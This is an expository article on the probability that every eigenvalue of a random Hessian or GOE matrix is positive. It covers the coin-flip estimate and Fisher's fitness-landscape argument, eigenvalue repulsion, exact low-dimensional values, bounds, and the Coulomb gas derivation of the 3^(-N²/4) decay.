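# How likely is it that every eigenvalue of a random Hessian is positive?

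## What does it mean for every Hessian eigenvalue to be positive, and what do coin flips predict?

The Hessian of a function of N variables is the symmetric N × N matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how the function curves around a point, and it matters most at critical points, where all the first derivatives are zero. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of N perpendicular directions. If every eigenvalue is positive at a critical point, the function curves upward in every direction, and the point is a local minimum.

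Researchers in several otherwise unrelated fields have asked how often every eigenvalue is positive when the Hessian is in some sense random. Majumdar's *Top eigenvalue of a Gaussian random matrix* lists ecology, glasses, string theory and random polynomials, and machine-learning researchers have studied the question too. The quickest estimate treats the signs of the N eigenvalues as independent fair coin flips, which gives a probability of 2^−N. For the standard random symmetric matrix, the true probability is far smaller, about 3^(−N²/4), while for the critical points of random functions it is often much closer to the coin-flip value.

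### Curvature at a critical point

The function f(x, y) = x² + xy + y² has a critical point at the origin, because its first derivatives, 2x + y and x + 2y, are both zero there. Its second derivative is 2 in x, 2 in y and 1 for the mixed pair, so its Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is also the second derivative of the function along a straight line in the eigenvector's direction. Here the eigenvalue is 3 along the line x = y and 1 along the line x = −y. Both are positive, so the origin is a minimum.

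Strengthening the coupling between the variables gives, for example, g(x, y) = x² + 4xy + y². Its Hessian has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2), with eigenvalues 6 and −2. The function g rises along the x-axis and the y-axis with the same curvature as f, but it falls along x = −y, so testing only the two axes would miss that the origin is a saddle. The diagonal entries of a Hessian are a poor guide to the function's shape when the off-diagonal entries are large, and with many variables there are many more entries off the diagonal than on it.

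The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions, because a symmetric matrix always has N real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N with perpendicular eigenvectors. A small step away from a critical point splits into distances v₁, …, v_N along those eigenvectors, and the function changes by

½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λ_N v_N²),

plus terms that are negligible for small steps. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every step raises the function. If all are negative, every step lowers it and the point is a local maximum. A mixture of signs makes a saddle. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, add the awkward case of a zero eigenvalue, for which second derivatives do not decide the matter. The function x³ is flat at zero without having a minimum or a maximum there, and a surface shaped like the bottom of a wine bottle has a whole ring of minima.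 A matrix with continuously distributed random entries has a zero eigenvalue with probability zero, so this case drops out of the random models.

The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of its Hessian. A minimum has index 0, a maximum has index N, and a saddle has an index between the two. Some authors, including Pascanu and colleagues, divide this number by N and call the fraction the index.

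### The coin-flip model and Fisher's letter

Suppose that each eigenvalue is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Then all N are positive with probability 2^−N, which is 1 in 1,024 for N = 10 and about 8 × 10^−31 for N = 100. The index, which is the number of negative eigenvalues, follows the same binomial distribution as the number of tails in N coin tosses, so at N = 100 about 96% of critical points have between 40 and 60 negative eigenvalues. In this model, a typical critical point in high dimension is a saddle with roughly equal numbers of negative and positive eigenvalues.

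The reasoning behind the coin-flip model is older than random matrix theory and comes from a dispute about evolution. In the early 1930s the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement on a fitness landscape, in which the height of each genetic makeup is its reproductive success. Natural selection pushes a population uphill, and Wright worried that it would get stuck on a low peak when there were "innumerable other peaks" that were higher. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher doubted that there were so many. Krug and Oros (2023) recount in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* that Fisher speculated in a 1931 letter that true peaks should be very rare, since most stationary points of a function on a high-dimensional space are saddles. Pahujani and Krug (2025) put the argument in terms of inequalities in *Complexity and accessibility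 of random landscapes*. A peak in one dimension has to satisfy a single inequality, and each further dimension adds more. If every direction has an even and independent chance of curving the right way, Fisher's argument becomes the coin-flip model. Wright conceded part of the point, replying that more dimensions give a better chance of a continuously upward path from one place to another.

Biologists have since found two weaknesses in this argument. The first is that a small share of a large number can still be a large number. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) mostly criticize Wright's theory in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, but they point out that the number of equilibria may grow so fast with dimension that the number of stable ones also grows, even though each equilibrium becomes less likely to be stable. Pahujani and Krug give a model where this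 happens. Each genotype is a string of L letters with an independent random fitness. With a two-letter alphabet, a string has L neighbours that differ from it in one letter, and it is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. By symmetry, this has probability 1/(L + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^L/(L + 1), which is about 93 for L = 10 and about 10^28 for L = 100. Peaks become a smaller share of genotypes as L grows, as Fisher's argument predicts, but there are still many of them, as Wright thought.

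That model also shows the second weakness. Its share of peaks falls only as 1/L, much more slowly than 2^−L, because a peak is a string with a higher value than all its neighbours, and there is no surface whose curvature could have the wrong sign. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) makes the general objection that Fisher's argument concerns differentiable functions and ignores the discrete structure of the space of genotypes. This is a serious objection in genetics, but it doesn't apply to functions of continuous variables, which are the ones that have Hessians.

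### A function for which the coin flips are exact

There is a class of functions for which the coin-flip model needs no approximation. Easther, Guth and Masoumi (2016), in *Counting Vacua in Random Landscapes*, use it as the simplest example of a string-theory landscape, an energy function of very many physical fields whose minima correspond to possible vacuum states of a universe. Let the function be a sum of unrelated one-variable functions,

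V(x₁, …, x_N) = V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + V_N(x_N).

No term of V contains two different variables, so every mixed second derivative is zero. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the second derivatives of the N functions V_i. A critical point of V is a choice of one critical point from each V_i. The minima and maxima of each V_i alternate, since a smooth curve must have a maximum between two neighbouring minima. If each V_i is periodic, it has equally many of both, say m minima and m maxima per period. The sum then has (2m)^N critical points in each period cell, of which m^N are minima, so the fraction that are minima is exactly 2^−N whatever the shapes of the V_i. Without periodicity the two counts can differ by one in each variable, which matters little if there are many critical points.

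The function cos x + cos y + cos z illustrates the pattern. Each variable has one maximum (at 0) and one minimum (at π) per period, so the function has eight critical points: one minimum, three saddles of index 1, three saddles of index 2 and one maximum. These counts are the binomial coefficients 1, 3, 3, 1. With N = 10 variables and m = 3 minima and three maxima in each, the share of minima is still 1 in 1,024, but there are 3^10 = 59,049 of them. A small share can therefore still be a large number, as in the first objection to Fisher.

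In the matrix version of this case, which Majumdar calls "a trivial problem", the diagonal entries are independent Gaussian numbers and all other entries are zero. The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so they are independent, and all of them are positive with probability exactly 2^−N. Both cases are easy because the variables are not coupled. The saddle of g above came entirely from coupling.

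### The Gaussian orthogonal ensemble

To allow for coupling, we can make the off-diagonal entries random too. The standard model that does this is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE). It consists of symmetric N × N matrices J whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The variance is 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it. Some authors use a different overall scale, which doesn't change the signs of the eigenvalues.

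The two variances look arbitrary, but they come out of a single formula. The probability density of the matrix is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ J_ij²),

where the sum runs over all N² entries. An off-diagonal entry appears in it twice, as J_ij and as J_ji, and so contributes exp(−J_ij²), which is a Gaussian of variance 1/2. A diagonal entry appears once and has variance 1. The sum of the squares of all the entries does not change when one rotates the coordinate axes. No direction in the N-dimensional space is special, therefore, and this is what the word "orthogonal" refers to. Diagonal matrices are the opposite extreme, since their eigenvectors always lie along the axes.

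When N is large, the eigenvalues of a GOE matrix spread out in a very regular way. Their density approaches

ρ(λ) = √(2N − λ²) / (πN)

between −√(2N) and √(2N), and is essentially zero outside. This is the semicircle law, which the physicist Eugene Wigner discovered in the 1950s. (On most scales the curve is half an ellipse.) For N = 100 the eigenvalues run from about −14.1 to 14.1, with between four and five of them per unit of length near zero.

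An eigenvalue picked at random from a GOE matrix J is positive with probability exactly 1/2 for every N, because J and −J are equally likely. The coin-flip model's even odds are therefore correct for the GOE, but its assumption of independence is wrong, because all the eigenvalues depend on the same entries and repel one another. For every eigenvalue to be positive, the whole left half of the semicircle, about fifty eigenvalues at N = 100, must move across zero into a region that other eigenvalues already occupy.

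### Exponential and super-exponential decay

That push makes P_N, the probability that every eigenvalue is positive, shrink much faster than 2^−N as N grows. Majumdar gives its leading behaviour as exp(−θN²) with θ = (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.275, which equals 3^(−N²/4). He and the physicist David Dean obtained this result in 2006.

A probability decays exponentially if it behaves like e^(−cN) for some fixed c > 0. The coin-flip value does, with c = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so each extra dimension halves it. Decay is super-exponential if it is faster than e^(−cN) for every c, however large. Under the N² law, the leading term 3^(−N²/4) shrinks by a larger factor with each added dimension. Going from 10 dimensions to 11 multiplies it by about 1/320, and going from 100 to 101 multiplies it by about 10^−24. From N = 37 onward, it is smaller even than e^(−10N), which shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 with each dimension.

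| N | Coin flips, 2^−N | Leading term for the GOE, 3^(−N²/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10^−3 | 1 × 10^−12 |
| 20 | 1 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−48 |
| 50 | 9 × 10^−16 | 6 × 10^−299 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 2 × 10^−1193 |

The right-hand column leaves out corrections that also depend on N, so it gives the order of magnitude of the exponent, not the exact probability. Writers sometimes blur the distinction between the two columns. For example, Pascanu and colleagues give the probability that an unconstrained Gaussian matrix has only positive eigenvalues as O(e^−N). This is correct as an upper bound, but at N = 100 the bound is more than a thousand orders of magnitude too high.

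### Random matrices and the Hessians of functions

The GOE probability in the table is the fraction of random matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. To learn how rare minima are among a function's critical points, we would have to find those points, compute the Hessian at each, and count how many have only positive eigenvalues. The table therefore implies that minima in 100 dimensions are super-exponentially rare only if the Hessians at the critical points are distributed like GOE matrices, and the sum of one-variable functions shows that they need not be.

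Easther and colleagues give a general reason for doubt, which is that a Hessian's entries at different points are related because they are all second derivatives of one function. In two variables, for instance, differentiating the x-curvature twice with respect to y gives the same result as differentiating the y-curvature twice with respect to x. Matrices drawn independently at each point would not satisfy this constraint.

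Topology also constrains the numbers of minima, maxima and saddles. On a surface that repeats periodically in both directions, the number of saddles must equal the number of minima plus the number of maxima, provided that no eigenvalue is zero at a critical point. For example, cos x + cos y has one minimum, one maximum and two saddles in each period. If a random function is as likely to appear upside down as right side up, minima and maxima are equally common on average, so there are two saddles for every minimum and a quarter of all critical points are minima, exactly as coin flips predict. A 2 × 2 GOE matrix gives about 4.8 saddles for every minimum. Easther and colleagues computed the proportions for Gaussian random functions of up to 100 variables and found that the fraction of minima was much closer to 2^−N than to e^(−αN²), where α is a positive constant.

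## Why do the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix repel one another, and what does that do in small dimensions?

Eigenvalue repulsion means that a random symmetric matrix is unlikely to have two nearly equal eigenvalues, because very few symmetric matrices do. Despite the name, no force acts between the eigenvalues. In two dimensions, elementary geometry shows why such matrices are rare and how their rarity affects the chance of a minimum.

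### Two eigenvalues

Take a 2 × 2 GOE matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), where a and c have variance 1 and b has variance 1/2. Its eigenvalues are

½(a + c) ± ½√((a − c)² + 4b²),

so the gap between them is s = √((a − c)² + 4b²). The gap closes only if a equals c and b is zero, which are two separate coincidences. In a diagonal matrix b is zero from the start, and a = c is enough.

The numbers X = a − c and Y = 2b are independent Gaussians with variance 2, and s is the distance of the point (X, Y) from the origin. For small ε, the chance that s < ε is proportional to the area of a disc of radius ε, and is about ε²/4. For a diagonal matrix, Y = 0, so the point only has to lie within ε of the origin on a line, and the chance is about 0.56ε. With ε = 0.1, the chances are about 0.25% for the full matrix and 5.6% for the diagonal one.

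Livan, Novaes and Vivo (2017), in *Introduction to Random Matrices: Theory and Practice*, derive the probability density of the gap, (s/2)exp(−s²/4), which is zero at s = 0 and grows in proportion to s for small s. By contrast, for many independent random points on a line, the distance between neighbours, measured in units of its average, has density e^(−s), which is highest at s = 0. At a conference in 1956, Wigner proposed the GOE curve, rescaled to an average gap of 1, as a guess at how the energy levels of a heavy nucleus are spaced.

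Counting the matrices that share a given pair of eigenvalues also shows this scarcity. Only one matrix, five times the identity, has both eigenvalues equal to 5. A circle of matrices has eigenvalues 4 and 6, with one matrix for each orientation of the two perpendicular eigenvectors. The circle's radius in the (X, Y) plane is the gap between the eigenvalues, so the circle shrinks to a point as the gap closes.

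The same coordinates give P_2. Let T = a + c, which also has variance 2 and is independent of X and Y. Both eigenvalues are positive when T is larger than the gap, that is, when

T > √(X² + Y²).

The point (X, Y, T) is equally likely to lie in any direction in three-dimensional space, and the condition describes a cone around the T-axis with a half-angle of 45°. The fraction of all directions inside such a cone is (1 − cos 45°)/2, so

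P_2 = (2 − √2)/4 ≈ 0.146.

A diagonal matrix has no Y, so the condition becomes T > |X|. This describes a 90° wedge in a plane, a quarter of the full circle, which gives the coin-flip value of 0.25. The off-diagonal entry doesn't change T, but it widens the average gap between the eigenvalues from 1.13 to 1.77, so their sum is less often large enough to keep the lower one above zero.

### The joint density of N eigenvalues

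For general N, the probability density of finding the eigenvalues at λ₁, …, λ_N is

C_N exp(−½ Σ λ_i²) ∏ |λ_i − λ_j|,

where the product runs over all pairs i < j and the constant C_N makes the total probability 1. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, credit the formula to Wigner. Livan and colleagues trace it further back, to a statistics paper of 1939.

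The exponential factor is the GOE density exp(−½ Σ J_ij²) rewritten, because the sum of squares, which no rotation changes, equals Σ λ_i².

The product is a Jacobian, the factor by which a change of variables stretches or shrinks volume. In polar coordinates this factor is r. A small patch of the plane spanning dr and dθ has area r dr dθ, because the same angle spans a shorter arc near the origin. Here the change of variables goes from the N(N + 1)/2 independent entries of J to its N eigenvalues and the N(N − 1)/2 angles that fix the directions of its eigenvectors.

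We can find the factor by writing J in the coordinates of its own eigenvectors, where it is diagonal, and changing it slightly. Increasing λ_i by dλ_i adds dλ_i to the i-th diagonal entry. Turning eigenvectors i and j through a small angle dθ_ij in the plane they span leaves the diagonal unchanged, to first order, and makes the entry in row i and column j equal to (λ_i − λ_j)dθ_ij. Each angle therefore contributes one factor |λ_i − λ_j| to the volume. Easther and colleagues reach the same result by treating the sum of the squared changes in the entries as a squared length. The angles appear nowhere else in the density, so integrating over them only changes the constant.

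If λ_i and λ_j are equal, rotating their eigenvectors within the plane they span leaves the matrix unchanged, so a whole range of angles gives the same matrix. A repeated eigenvalue therefore removes two numbers from the description of a matrix, one eigenvalue and one angle. Geometrically, the matrices with a repeated eigenvalue form a set of codimension two, meaning it has two fewer dimensions than the space of symmetric matrices (Breiding, Kozhasov and Lerario, 2017, *Random Spectrahedra*). As in the 2 × 2 case, two coincidences are needed for eigenvalues to be equal in every dimension.

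The product has N(N − 1)/2 factors, one for each pair of eigenvalues, so all the eigenvalues are much less likely to be positive than the coin-flip model implies. The semicircle law predicts that the eigenvalues are spread between −√(2N) and √(2N). Squeezing the same pattern into the positive half of that interval halves every difference, so the product shrinks by a factor of 2^(N(N−1)/2). That factor is about 4 × 10^13 for N = 10 (45 pairs) and about 10^1490 for N = 100 (4,950 pairs). In the coin-flip model, the probability falls by only a factor of 2 for each eigenvalue. The eigenvalues could stay as far apart by spreading out to larger positive values, but then the exponential factor would fall instead, by a factor whose exponent is also of order N².

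### Exact values in low dimensions

Integrating the joint density over positive eigenvalues gives P_N. Dedieu and Malajovich (2007), in *On the number of minima of a random polynomial*, list the results for one, two and three dimensions, of which the last is

P_3 = (π − 2√2)/(4π) ≈ 0.0249.

They also consider a quadratic function of N variables, which generically has exactly one critical point. If its coefficients are independent Gaussians whose variances make the matrix of its quadratic part a GOE matrix, that point is a minimum with probability P_N.

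Exact values for larger N come from number theory. In *What is the probability that a random integral quadratic form has an integral zero?*, Bhargava, Cremona and colleagues (2015) needed the probability that a random quadratic form takes both positive and negative values, meaning that its matrix has eigenvalues of both signs. Since all-positive and all-negative matrices are equally likely, this probability is 1 − 2P_N. They put the eigenvalues in order to remove the absolute values from the product, recognised the result as a determinant, and used an identity of N. G. de Bruijn to reduce the N-fold integral to an expression built from one- and two-dimensional integrals. The method works for any N, and the answers combine √2 with powers of 1/π. For example, P_4 = 1/4 − √2/16 − 1/(2π).

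| N | Coin flips, 2^−N | GOE, P_N | Coin flips divided by GOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.146 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0249 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.00246 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.000140 | 220 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 4.6 × 10^−6 | 3,400 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 8.8 × 10^−8 | 89,000 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 1.0 × 10^−9 | 4 million |

The values for N = 4 and N = 5 agree with those that follow from the numerical integrals of Easther and colleagues, who computed how often each number of negative eigenvalues occurs in GOE matrices of up to five dimensions. At N = 5, repulsion also makes it rarer for all but one of the eigenvalues to share a sign. Only 7.5% of GOE matrices have one or four negative eigenvalues, compared with 31% under coin flips, while 92% have two or three, compared with 62.5%.

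The N² law is already visible in the table. Going from N = 2 to N = 3 multiplies P_N by 0.170, and the next two steps multiply it by 0.099 and 0.057. Each multiplier is about 0.58 times the one before, and this pattern continues down the column. If P_N behaves like exp(−θN²), each multiplier is e^(−2θ) times the one before, which is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for θ = (ln 3)/4. The leading term 3^(−N²/4) is still a poor estimate of P_N in these dimensions because the corrections to it matter. At N = 8 it gives 2.3 × 10^−8, more than twenty times the exact value.

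Drawing matrices at random and counting those with only positive eigenvalues stops being practical at about N = 7. Saito, Iba and Hukushima (2010), in *Multicanonical sampling of rare events in random matrices*, reached larger N with a biased random walk through the space of matrices. Each step proposes a change to one entry, then accepts or rejects it using a weight assigned to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The program adjusts the weights until the walk visits every value of the largest eigenvalue about equally often, including values that ordinary sampling would never reach. Dividing out the weights then recovers the true probabilities. Using 3 to 4.5 billion matrix diagonalisations for each size, they estimated the probability that all eigenvalues are negative, which equals P_N by symmetry, up to N = 40, where it is about 10^−200. Their values agree with the fit ln P_N ≈ −0.272N² −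 0.493N + 0.244, which Dean and Majumdar had obtained by another numerical method.

### An upper bound from pairs of axes

Simple arguments also show, without any integrals, that P_N must fall super-exponentially but no faster than e^(−N²).

The diagonal entry J_ii is the curvature along the i-th axis, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues must have only positive diagonal entries. The probability of this is 2^−N, the same as for a diagonal matrix, so P_N is at most 2^−N in every dimension.

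The off-diagonal entries lower this ceiling. The function must also curve upward in the plane of any two axes i and j, which requires

J_ij² < J_ii J_jj.

In two dimensions, this condition and a positive diagonal are enough to make every eigenvalue positive, and 59% of the matrices with a positive diagonal satisfy it. In N dimensions there are N(N − 1)/2 such conditions. An off-diagonal entry is typically about 0.7 in size, but with so many entries a good number are much larger, and their conditions hold only if the corresponding diagonal entries are large enough.

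To turn this into a bound, let h = √(½ ln N) and suppose first that at least half of the diagonal entries exceed h. A single diagonal entry does so with probability at most ½N^(−1/4), so N/2 of them do with a probability of order N^(−N/8). (The factors of 1/2, including those for the other entries being positive, cancel the number of ways of choosing which half is large.) If instead more than half of the diagonal entries lie between 0 and h, then all of the roughly N²/8 off-diagonal entries that link them must be smaller than h in size. Each one exceeds h in size with a probability of about N^(−1/2), up to a factor of order √(ln N). The expected number that do so therefore grows almost as fast as N^(3/2), and because the entries are independent, the probability that none do is roughly e raised to minus that number. For large N this is far smaller than N^(−N/8).

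Either way, P_N is at most of order

N^(−N/8) = exp(−⅛ N ln N).

The decay is super-exponential, because (ln N)/8 eventually exceeds any fixed constant. The bound is numerically weak, since it falls below 2^−N only for N above 256. A better choice of h raises the 1/8 to almost 1/4, but conditions on pairs of axes can never give an exponent of order N². Raising the whole diagonal to about √(2 ln N) satisfies nearly all of these conditions at once, and such a diagonal has probability about exp(−N ln N).

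Raising the diagonal in this way still leaves the matrix far from positive definite. At N = 100 the diagonal entries are about 3, which is enough to make the curvature positive for every pair of axes, but the lowest eigenvalue is about −11. The remaining negative curvature lies along directions that mix many axes. Dedieu and Malajovich account for all directions using the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of very rare events. They prove that P_N ≤ γe^(−βN²) for some positive constants β and γ, which they do not determine.

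### A lower bound from shifting the spectrum

A lower bound on the probability that every eigenvalue is positive requires only one sufficiently likely way for that to happen. The simplest is to raise every diagonal entry by the same amount. Let t be the average of the diagonal entries and write J = tI + J₀, where I is the identity matrix. Adding tI to J₀ adds t to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The average t is Gaussian with variance 1/N and is independent of J₀.

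The lowest eigenvalue of J₀ is almost always close to −√(2N). Breiding and colleagues quote estimates that the lowest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix, divided by √(2N), differs from −1 by order N^(−2/3) on average, and subtracting the small number t hardly changes this. J is therefore positive if t is slightly more than √(2N). The standard deviation of t is 1/√N, so this is a fluctuation of √2·N standard deviations. Its probability is about exp(−N²), so P_N cannot be much smaller.

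*Cosmology From Random Multifield Potentials*, by Aazami and Easther, uses a different form of the same split into an average and a remainder. They fix the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues and calculate exactly the probability that the lowest eigenvalue is positive given those gaps. They then guess that the gaps are those of N eigenvalues evenly spread between 0 and √(2N), which gives a probability of about exp(−N²/4). The exponent is close to the correct 0.275N², but partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out how unlikely such narrow gaps are. In their simulations, the fraction of matrices whose eigenvalues all had the same sign fell roughly as exp(−0.325N²), which is steeper than the large-N rate because the matrices were small.

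The joint density shows how much a real squeeze costs. Multiply all the eigenvalues by a factor k smaller than 1, then shift them up until the lowest is at zero. The N(N − 1)/2 differences shrink by k each, while the shift, now only k√(2N), becomes cheaper. To leading order the probability changes by a factor of

exp(−N²[(5k² − 1)/4 − ½ ln k]).

Without squeezing, k = 1, and this is exp(−N²) again. The best choice is k = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, which gives 5^(−N²/4), or about exp(−0.40N²). With this k, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is the same as before the move, so the exponential factor in the density is unchanged, and the density falls only because the product of differences shrinks.

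This calculation keeps the semicircular shape of the spectrum and changes only its width and position. Allowing the shape to change too makes a more probable arrangement of the eigenvalues possible, and the 5 becomes a 3.

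## How does the Coulomb gas give a decay of 3^(−N²/4)?

The exact formulas for P_N grow longer with each dimension and do not show how fast the probability falls. Dean and Majumdar found the rate with a method from statistical physics. They treated the N eigenvalues as charged particles on a line and found the lowest-energy arrangement with no particle below zero. Its energy minus that of the ordinary semicircle gives the constant (ln 3)/4.

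### Eigenvalues as charges on a line

The joint density of the eigenvalues is C_N exp(−½ Σ λ_i²) ∏ |λ_i − λ_j|. Because a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, the density equals C_N e^(−E), with

E = ½ Σ λ_i² − Σ ln|λ_i − λ_j|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. In statistical physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The eigenvalues of a GOE matrix therefore follow the same distribution as N particles at temperature 1 whose energy is E. The first term acts like a spring that pulls each particle towards zero with force λ_i. The second term makes particles repel, and a particle at λ_j pushes one at λ_i with force 1/(λ_i − λ_j). In a two-dimensional world, electric charges of the same sign would repel each other in just this way, which is why physicists call the model a Coulomb gas.

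Cunden, Facchi and Vivo (2015), in *A shortcut through the Coulomb gas method for spectral linear statistics*, trace the picture to Wigner in the 1950s and to a series of papers by Freeman Dyson in the 1960s. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2006), added a hard wall. Let Z_N(ζ) be the integral of e^(−E) over all arrangements in which every particle lies above ζ. Physicists call such an integral a partition function. Then

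P_N = Z_N(0) / Z_N(−∞).

The numerator is the total weight of the arrangements that lie to the right of a wall at zero, and the denominator is the weight of all arrangements. The constant C_N cancels.

### Energy of order N² and entropy of order N

The spring term of E adds up N contributions of size λ², and the repulsion adds up about N²/2 pairs. The two can balance only if λ² is of order N, so it is natural to write λ_i = √N μ_i. The energy becomes

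(N/2) Σ μ_i² − Σ ln|μ_i − μ_j|,

plus a constant that is the same with and without the wall. Both terms are now of order N².

When N is large, a smooth density ρ(μ) can replace the list of positions, with ρ(μ)dμ standing for the fraction of eigenvalues between μ and μ + dμ. The energy is then N² times

𝓔[ρ] = ½ ∫ μ² ρ(μ) dμ − ½ ∬ ρ(μ) ρ(μ′) ln|μ − μ′| dμ dμ′.

Many different arrangements share the same density, and the logarithm of their number is the entropy. To count them, we divide the line into narrow bins of equal width and let p_k be the fraction of eigenvalues in bin k. The number of ways to distribute N labelled eigenvalues among the bins is N! / ((Np₁)! (Np₂)! …), which is about exp(−N Σ p_k ln p_k), so the entropy is only of order N. In an ordinary gas, each particle interacts with its near neighbours, so energy and entropy both grow in proportion to N. Here every charge acts on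 every other charge, so the energy grows as N² and outweighs the entropy for large N. At N = 100, the wall raises the lowest possible energy by about 2,747, while the terms of order N change ln P_N by only about 38.

A single density therefore dominates each partition function, namely the one with the smallest 𝓔. This is the saddle-point approximation, and it turns the probability into a difference between two minimum energies:

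P_N ≈ exp(−N²(𝓔_wall − 𝓔_free)).

### The density behind the wall

At the minimum, moving a little charge from one occupied place to another must leave the energy unchanged to first order. Hence, wherever there is charge,

μ²/2 + C = ∫ ρ(μ′) ln|μ − μ′| dμ′

for some constant C. Differentiating with respect to μ gives a balance of forces:

μ = PV ∫ ρ(μ′) / (μ − μ′) dμ′.

The left side is the pull of the spring and the right side is the combined push of the other charges. PV (principal value) means that the integral omits a tiny symmetric interval around μ, so that a charge does not push itself.

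Without a wall, the solution is the semicircle (1/π)√(2 − μ²). With a wall at zero, the charges occupy an interval from 0 to some unknown upper end L. Dean and Majumdar solve the equation with a theorem of the mathematician Francesco Tricomi, which inverts integrals of this type. If g(x) = PV ∫ f(y)/(x − y) dy on the interval from 0 to L, then

f(x) = −[1 / (π²√(x(L − x)))] · { PV ∫ √(y(L − y)) g(y)/(x − y) dy + C′ },

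where C′ is a free constant. Here g(y) = y, and the integral in the braces equals π(x² − Lx/2 − L²/8).

There is no wall at the upper end, so the density has to fall to zero there. Otherwise the formula would give an infinite density at L, with nothing to hold the charges in. Setting C′ = −3πL²/8 makes the expression in braces vanish at x = L. It then factorises as π(x − L)(x + L/2), and the density is

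f(x) = (1/2π) √((L − x)/x) (L + 2x).

The total charge is 3L²/8. It must equal 1, so L = √(8/3) ≈ 1.633.

In the original units, the eigenvalues of a GOE matrix that happens to be positive definite run from 0 to about 1.63√N, whereas the ordinary semicircle runs from about −1.41√N to 1.41√N. For N = 100, the largest eigenvalue moves from about 14.1 to 16.3, and the smallest moves from −14.1 to just above zero. The range shrinks by a factor of √3, from 28.3 to 16.3.

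The density is infinite at the wall, where it grows like 1/√x. The spring hardly pulls on a charge just to the right of the wall, because the charge is close to zero, but almost all the other charges lie to its right and push it left. In the semicircle, an equal number of charges to the left of zero push back. With the wall in place, only the charges between this charge and the wall can push back, and they can balance the others only if many of them sit very close to it. This has to hold at every distance from the wall, so the density keeps rising as the wall gets nearer. The charge on a long metal strip collects at the edges for the same reason.

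When all the eigenvalues of a GOE matrix with N = 100 are positive, about 28 of them lie between 0 and 1.6, compared with about seven in an ordinary GOE matrix. Integrating the density near zero gives a lowest eigenvalue of roughly 2.3/N^(3/2), or about 0.002 at N = 100, which is about a hundredth of the usual spacing between eigenvalues near zero. A minimum with such a Hessian is therefore almost flat in many directions. Dean and Majumdar point out that in a field theory these directions would correspond to particles of almost zero mass.

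### Where the 3 comes from

It remains to compute the two energies. Multiplying the equation for C by ρ and integrating removes the double integral and leaves

𝓔 = ¼ ∫ μ²ρ(μ) dμ − C/2.

With the wall, setting μ = 0 in the same equation shows that C is the average of ln x over the density f. The substitution x = L sin²φ turns both averages into elementary integrals. The average of x² is exactly 1/2, and C = ln(L/4) − 1/2. Therefore

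𝓔_wall = 3/8 − ½ ln(L/4) = (3 + ln 36)/8 ≈ 0.823.

The semicircle has the same formula with its own width, 2√2, in place of L:

𝓔_free = (3 + ln 4)/8 ≈ 0.548.

The difference is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two widths. Since that ratio is √3,

𝓔_wall − 𝓔_free = ½ ln √3 = (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.2747,

and P_N ≈ exp(−(ln 3/4)N²) = 3^(−N²/4).

The average of μ² is 1/2 both with and without the wall. Multiplying every μ by k keeps all the charges on the same side of a wall at zero and changes 𝓔 by ½(k² − 1) times the average of μ², minus ½ ln k. At a minimum, this change must be zero to first order around k = 1, so the average must be 1/2. The Gaussian factor exp(−½ Σ λ_i²) is therefore the same, to leading order, for the typical matrix and for the typical positive definite one, and the decay comes from the product of differences. Confining the eigenvalues to the positive half-line divides the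 geometric mean of the distances between them by √3. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the product shrinks by a factor of 3^(N²/4). For the squeezed semicircle of the previous section, the distances shrink by a factor of √5, because its charges don't pile up at the wall and so are closer together on average.

This solution also shows that, in the most likely way for a GOE matrix to be positive, shifting the spectrum up and squeezing it contribute almost equally to the exponent. In the earlier split J = tI + J₀, the average diagonal entry t is also the average eigenvalue. Shifting the spectrum without squeezing it would need t ≈ 1.41√N, but in the optimal arrangement t is only (L³/8)√N ≈ 0.54√N. The probability of so large an average is about exp(−0.148N²), and the probability that the lowest eigenvalue of J₀ then lies above −0.54√N is about exp(−0.127N²).

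### A wall at any height

The calculation works in the same way for a wall at z√N, which gives the probability that every eigenvalue exceeds z√N. If x now measures the distance from the wall, the density is

f(x) = (1/2π) √((L − x)/x) (L + 2x + 2z), with L = (2/3)(√(z² + 6) − z),

and the probability is about exp(−θ(z)N²), where

θ(z) = (1/108) [36z² − z⁴ + (15z + z³)√(z² + 6) + 27 ln 18 − 54 ln(√(z² + 6) − z)].

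At z = 0 this reduces to (27/108)(ln 18 − ln 6) = (ln 3)/4. At z = −√2, the lower edge of the semicircle, L + 2z is zero, so the density is no longer infinite at the wall and f is the semicircle itself. A wall below that edge doesn't touch any charges, so θ stays at zero.

| Wall position z√N at N = 100 | θ(z) | exp(−θ(z)N²) |
|---|---|---|
| −14.1 (edge of the semicircle) | 0 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.0079 | 10^−34 |
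| −5 | 0.0795 | 10^−345 |
| 0 | 0.2747 | 10^−1193 |
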